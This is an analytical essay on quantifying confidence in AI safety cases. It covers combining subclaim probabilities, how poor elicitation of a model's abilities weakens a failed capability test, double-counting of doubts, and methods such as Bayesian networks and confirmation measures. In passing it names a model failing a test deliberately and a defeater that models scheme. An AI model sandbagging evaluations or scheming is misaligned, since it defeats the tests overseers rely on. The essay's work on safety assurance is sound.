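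Bloomfield and Rushby offer two rules for combining the probabilities of subclaims in Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the probabilities that the subclaims are true. The other, the "sum of doubts", adds up the probabilities that each subclaim is false and subtracts the total from one. This second rule doesn't assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. If doubts overlap, the chance that at least one subclaim is false is less than the total, so the rule gives a lower limit on the probability that all the subclaims are true, however they are related.

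Bloomfield and Rushby expect any reasonable estimate to fall between the results of these two rules, but that range is too narrow. Barrett and colleagues point out that several parts of a safety case may depend on the same budget and team, in which case they will tend to succeed or fail together. The chance that all of them are true is then higher than the product of their individual probabilities. Assessors can avoid guessing at the relationship by judging each subclaim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The product is then exact, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people assessing a sound case already judge its subclaims this way.

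Dependence between two lines of evidence weakens a safety case when a developer offers both for the same claim and either would be enough. If each line has a 10% chance of being worthless and the chances are independent, the chance that both are worthless is 1%. If they share a flaw, such as the same weak prompts, that chance could be as high as 10%. Separate qualifiers on each line don't show this dependence.

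Assigning numbers also shows how much confidence a long argument needs in each part. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a cyber misuse case, whose main claim was that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. To reach 95% confidence in that claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every part, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. With their illustrative values, which ranged from 60% to 90%, multiplying gave 17% and adding the doubts gave zero. The true figure could have been anywhere from zero to 60%, the confidence in the weakest part.

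This arithmetic gives thorough cases the lowest results. If 256 pieces of evidence and assumptions are each 99% likely and independent, the chance that all are true is under 8%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that breaking a large step into smaller ones should make each step easier to justify, so the individual probabilities should rise as their number grows. They also allow an author to multiply a result by a factor for strong justification. The reply is sound, but the factor is another judgement, and an author who dislikes a low result can use it to raise the result.

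A safety case could keep verbal qualifiers but define them by a different rule. Freeman's *Argument Strength, the Toulmin Model, and Ampliative Probability* explains the strength of Toulmin's arguments with a concept from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Cohen graded a generalisation by how many kinds of relevant challenge it had survived, and on his scale two claims together are as strong as the weaker one. "Very likely" might then mean that a claim held up when testers varied the prompts, the tools and the networks, and three such claims would jointly still be "very likely". This scale suits the rebuttal field because each grade corresponds to exceptions that testers have ruled out. But it does not estimate how many break-ins to expect, which the person approving a release needs to know.

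### A test that may not have worked

The testers might have failed to draw out the model's full ability. A yes-or-no "unless" entry can say so, but it cannot show how much the possibility should reduce confidence. The calculation needs only a few assumptions, all invented here:

1. A model that lacks the ability always fails the test, and a capable model fails it 5% of the time. Failure is therefore 20 times as likely if the model lacks the ability.
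2. If the developer began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, the odds after a failure are 20 to 1. Belief that the model lacks the ability is 20/21, or 95%.
3. Now add a 20% chance of poor elicitation, in which case even a capable model is certain to fail. A capable model's overall chance of failing becomes 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24.
4. Failure is now only about 4 times as likely if the model lacks the ability, because 1 ÷ 0.24 is about 4.2. Belief falls to 4.2/5.2, or 81%.

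None of the formats compared earlier would give that answer. Until the doubt is resolved, TAL leaves the claim standing and Assurance 2.0 leaves it unsupported. Neither result shows that the evidence still favours the claim by about 4 to 1.

After the model fails the test, the correct level of belief is 81%. A poor test makes every model fail, so the failure makes poor elicitation more likely, raising its probability from 20% to 32%. A good test would justify 95% belief and a worthless one would leave belief at 50%, and weighting these by 68% and 32% gives 81%. The intuitive calculation uses the original weights of 80% and 20%, which gives 86% and is too high.

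| Chance of poor elicitation before the test | How strongly failure favours inability | Belief that the model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 81% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 66% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the same probability model, reducing the chance of poor elicitation helps more than running more attempts. If the developer ran so many more attempts that a capable AI model could no longer fail by luck, but the chance of poor elicitation stayed at 20%, belief would rise only from 81% to 83%. Halving that chance without any extra attempts would raise belief to 87%. These figures illustrate Rushby's warning that further testing cannot repair evidence with a basic flaw.

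The result also depends on the developer's belief before the test, and even odds are a generous starting point for a safety case. If the developer started with only a 10% belief that the model lacked the ability, the perfect test would raise it to 69% and the doubtful one to 32%. An author who writes "probably" after the first test and "possibly" after the second has not told the reader whether the choice of word reflects the test or the starting assumption.

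### Counting the same doubt twice

The qualifier "almost certainly" in Petersen's case is based on the figure for all Swedes, so it already allows for the possibility that he was born in Spain. A reader who sees the same possibility under "unless" and becomes more doubtful has counted it twice. In the invented figures above, people born in Roman Catholic countries make up about half of Sweden's Roman Catholics, so proof that Petersen was born in Sweden would lower the chance that he is a Roman Catholic from 2% to 1% and make the claim stronger than it was at first.

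Toulmin's layout makes it easy to count the same doubt twice, because an author is supposed to choose the qualifier with the exceptions in mind. Suppose the developer reports 81% belief, having allowed for poor elicitation, and also lists poor elicitation as a rebuttal. A reviewer who takes off a further 20% of that figure for the open rebuttal arrives at about 65%. The opposite mistake, in which nobody counts the doubt, is more dangerous. It can happen when the developer reports 95% without allowing for poor elicitation and lists it only as a rebuttal, while the reviewer assumes that the 95% already covers it.

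Assigning probabilities does not by itself prevent a doubt from being counted twice. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, the evidence gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that monitoring will detect every new type of attack within a day. The defeater is that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks. Refuting it raises that probability to 0.85 and confidence in the main claim from 0.17 to 0.25. Barrett and colleagues label the starting values "no defeaters", but refuting a doubt can raise a probability only if the doubt had already lowered it. A team that started at 0.6 and then subtracted something for the open defeater would be counting it twice.

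Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should restore the original confidence or increase it. The elicitation example suggests that this depends only on whether the original figure already allowed for the doubt. If the developer started at 95% because nobody had thought of poor elicitation, raising the doubt lowers confidence to 81% and refuting it restores the 95%. If the developer started at 81% because they had already allowed for the doubt, refuting it increases confidence to 95%, based on the same evidence as in the first case.

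Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly address one version of the problem in Assurance 2.0, where evidence comes with a sideclaim about whether it is trustworthy. An assessor can take everything in that sideclaim into account when judging the evidence, or judge the evidence alone and multiply by confidence in the sideclaim. Either method is acceptable, but using both would penalise the argument twice for the same doubt. How to treat a challenged claim is less clear. Their software lets users leave its probability unchanged, reduce it or set it to zero, and a reader cannot interpret the result without knowing which option they chose.

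### Calculating the qualifier

One solution is to stop choosing the qualifier by hand. In a Bayesian network, an author draws the uncertain statements as linked nodes, enters probabilities for how they affect one another, and calculates the rest. The elicitation example is a very small network, and Toulmin's parts fit into it:

| Toulmin's part | Place in the network |
|---|---|
| Claim | A node for whether the model lacks the ability |
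| Grounds | The observed result, that the model failed |
| Warrant | The probabilities that capable and incapable models fail |
| Backing | The data behind those probabilities |
| Rebuttal | A node for poor elicitation, at 20% |
| Qualifier | The calculated belief, 81% |

An author who follows the rules counts each doubt only once in the calculation. The network can also represent a flaw that several tests share. But somebody has to supply many probabilities. A full table for a claim with ten yes-or-no premises needs 1,024, one for each combination of true and false premises.

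Dempster-Shafer theory, another popular approach, lets an author leave part of the probability unassigned. The developer could assign 80% to the model lacking the ability and leave the other 20% unassigned, which distinguishes a lack of information from evidence that the model is dangerous. This makes the theory an attractive replacement for "presumably", but its standard rule for combining opinions can give very strange results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example about medical diagnosis. In a version of his example for the failed test, one reviewer is 99% sure that the model lacks the ability and gives 1% to deliberate failure. Another is 99% sure that the elicitation was poor and also gives 1% to deliberate failure. If only one explanation can be right, the rule discards everything on which the reviewers conflict and assigns 100% to deliberate failure, although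 both thought it very unlikely.

The best-known critics of such methods are Graydon and Holloway (2016). In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined 12 proposals, five based on Bayesian networks, five on Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and two on other methods. When they slightly changed the inventors' published examples, every method whose example they could reproduce gave implausible results. They also objected that the inventors rarely ran experiments or checked historical cases, and that most only showed an example in which the answer looked reasonable.

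Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, explain part of what went wrong. A Bayesian network also counts the cases in which a premise is false, and experts have little basis for estimating how likely the conclusion is in those cases. Suppose an argument has two independent premises, each 90% likely, and the conclusion is 95% likely if both are true. If an expert says the conclusion is still 80% likely when at least one premise is false, the overall figure is 92%. If somebody then proves a crucial premise false, the figure falls only to 80%.

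They solve this by counting only the cases in which every premise is true. In that example, the result is 0.95 × 0.81, or 77%, and it falls to zero if a premise is false. They present this as a lower limit on belief, not as the belief itself. They report that the method gave sensible values for the modified examples on which the earlier methods had failed.

This repair works well for arguments that need all their premises, but less well for arguments that don't. Nešić and colleagues treat any argument that still holds after losing a premise as containing an irrelevant premise. But some claims stay well supported after losing one of several lines of evidence, and their rule would give such claims no support. Passing the known counterexamples also shows only that the method avoids known mistakes, not that it gives accurate numbers.

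Bloomfield and Rushby offer a different reply. They suspect that the 12 methods failed because each tried to measure both how confident people should be and whether the argument made sense. Assurance 2.0 uses logic to check whether an argument makes sense, and calculates probabilities only for arguments that pass. In 2024 they had not yet tried Graydon and Holloway's examples on their own tools. The separation would prevent some absurd results, such as high confidence in an argument with a false premise. It is less helpful for learned systems, because their arguments may never pass the logical check and so would get no probability. Those are the cases in which people most need to know whether a doubt leaves belief at 81% or 50%.

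### Confirmation measures

Assurance 2.0 evaluates each piece of evidence before combining probabilities. A high probability after a test does not show that the test provided good evidence, because the probability may have been high beforehand. If a developer was 95% sure that a model lacked an ability and is 96% sure after it fails a test, the failure was only about 1.3 times as likely for an incapable model as for a capable one. The 96% is higher than the 81% in the elicitation example, but the test provided much weaker evidence.

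Confirmation measures address this by comparing probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several, including one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. It is the logarithm of how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)]

With logarithms to base 10, the failed test scores 1.3 if the elicitation was certainly good. A 20% chance of poor elicitation cuts this to 0.6, so the measure expresses a partial undercutting defeater as lost weight, in this case more than half. The weights of separate tests can be added if the tests are independent once one knows whether the claim is true. Repeating the test with the same weak prompts would not meet that condition. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend seeking a second piece of evidence that would be surprising, even given the first, unless the claim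 is true.

This is the most useful of the remedies for a single test, because the author has to consider how a dangerous model would have performed. It does not determine how much weight is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying out numbers to find a suitable threshold, but prefer that assessors apply the ideas informally rather than enforce a fixed score.

### Where the numbers come from

All these methods need someone to supply figures such as the 20%. Barrett and colleagues tried using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini as a panel of experts, with assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst, and had them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those from the Metaculus website. They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to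 hold.

The panel's answers were between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight defeaters, and 19% for the possibility that models scheme. Repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour. The estimates are reproducible, but 50 copies of one model may share the same errors, just as ten attempts on one network may share the same outcome. Many of the defeaters also lack answers that anyone can check later, unlike forecasting questions.

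A developer might do better with its own records. Suppose it reviews 50 earlier evaluations that concluded a model lacked some ability, and finds that better prompts or tools later overturned ten of them. It could then reasonably start with an estimate near 20% that a new conclusion of this kind is wrong, though that would be too low if some flaws were never found. The review would also supply some of the historical evidence that Graydon and Holloway found missing.

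Many engineers would prefer to avoid numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. In *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, Holloway and Wasson (2021) allow that somebody may one day discover a mathematical theory of confidence, "but that day is not today, and that theory is not probability". They recommend agreeing on a standard in words instead, as courts do with "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal trials and "more likely than not" in civil ones.

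Holloway and Wasson's example somewhat undermines their warning against precise figures. Jeremiah picks a whole number from 1 to 20, and the argument concludes that it is less than 12. Holloway and Wasson say that this meets the civil standard of proof but not the criminal one. The obvious reason is that 11 of the 20 numbers are below 12, which makes the probability 55% if each is equally likely. Their warning is stronger where nobody can count the possibilities, because a precise figure would suggest knowledge that no one has.

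Rough numbers can still help a team decide what to investigate. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by adding the probability that each one holds to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then dividing by the effort of resolving it. Addition is a poor choice because a defeater that almost certainly holds but hardly matters can outrank a less likely one that matters a great deal. Multiplying the two figures would avoid this. Either way, the ranking can be useful even if every probability is somewhat too high or too low.

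### What a usable qualifier contains

A qualifier for test evidence needs enough detail for a reader to recalculate it and to see which doubts it covers. For the invented evaluation, it might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and conditions | One attempt to break into a small company network, using the tools on the test list |
| Success rate and confidence level | Below 9.5% at 95% confidence if the elicitation was good, counting the ten attempts on each network as one |
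| Belief that the model lacks the ability | 81%, starting from 50% |
| Doubts already included | A 20% chance of poor elicitation |
| Doubts not included | Whether the practice networks resemble real ones; whether the scoring was correct |
| Range | 66% to 91%, if the chance of poor elicitation is between 50% and 5% |

The entries on doubts prevent double counting, and the range keeps 81% from looking more precise than it is. If the claim supports a larger one, the author should also say whether a single flaw could affect several subclaims. The rebuttal field is still needed for doubts that the number leaves out. Without it, a reader could not tell that 81% assumes realistic networks.

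When nobody can put a credible figure on a doubt, the author can work backwards from the decision. Suppose the company will release the model only if it is at least 90% sure that the model lacks the ability. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of poor elicitation would have to be below about 6%. Reviewers who cannot agree whether the figure is 15% or 40% might still agree that it is above 6%, which would be enough to reject the claim.
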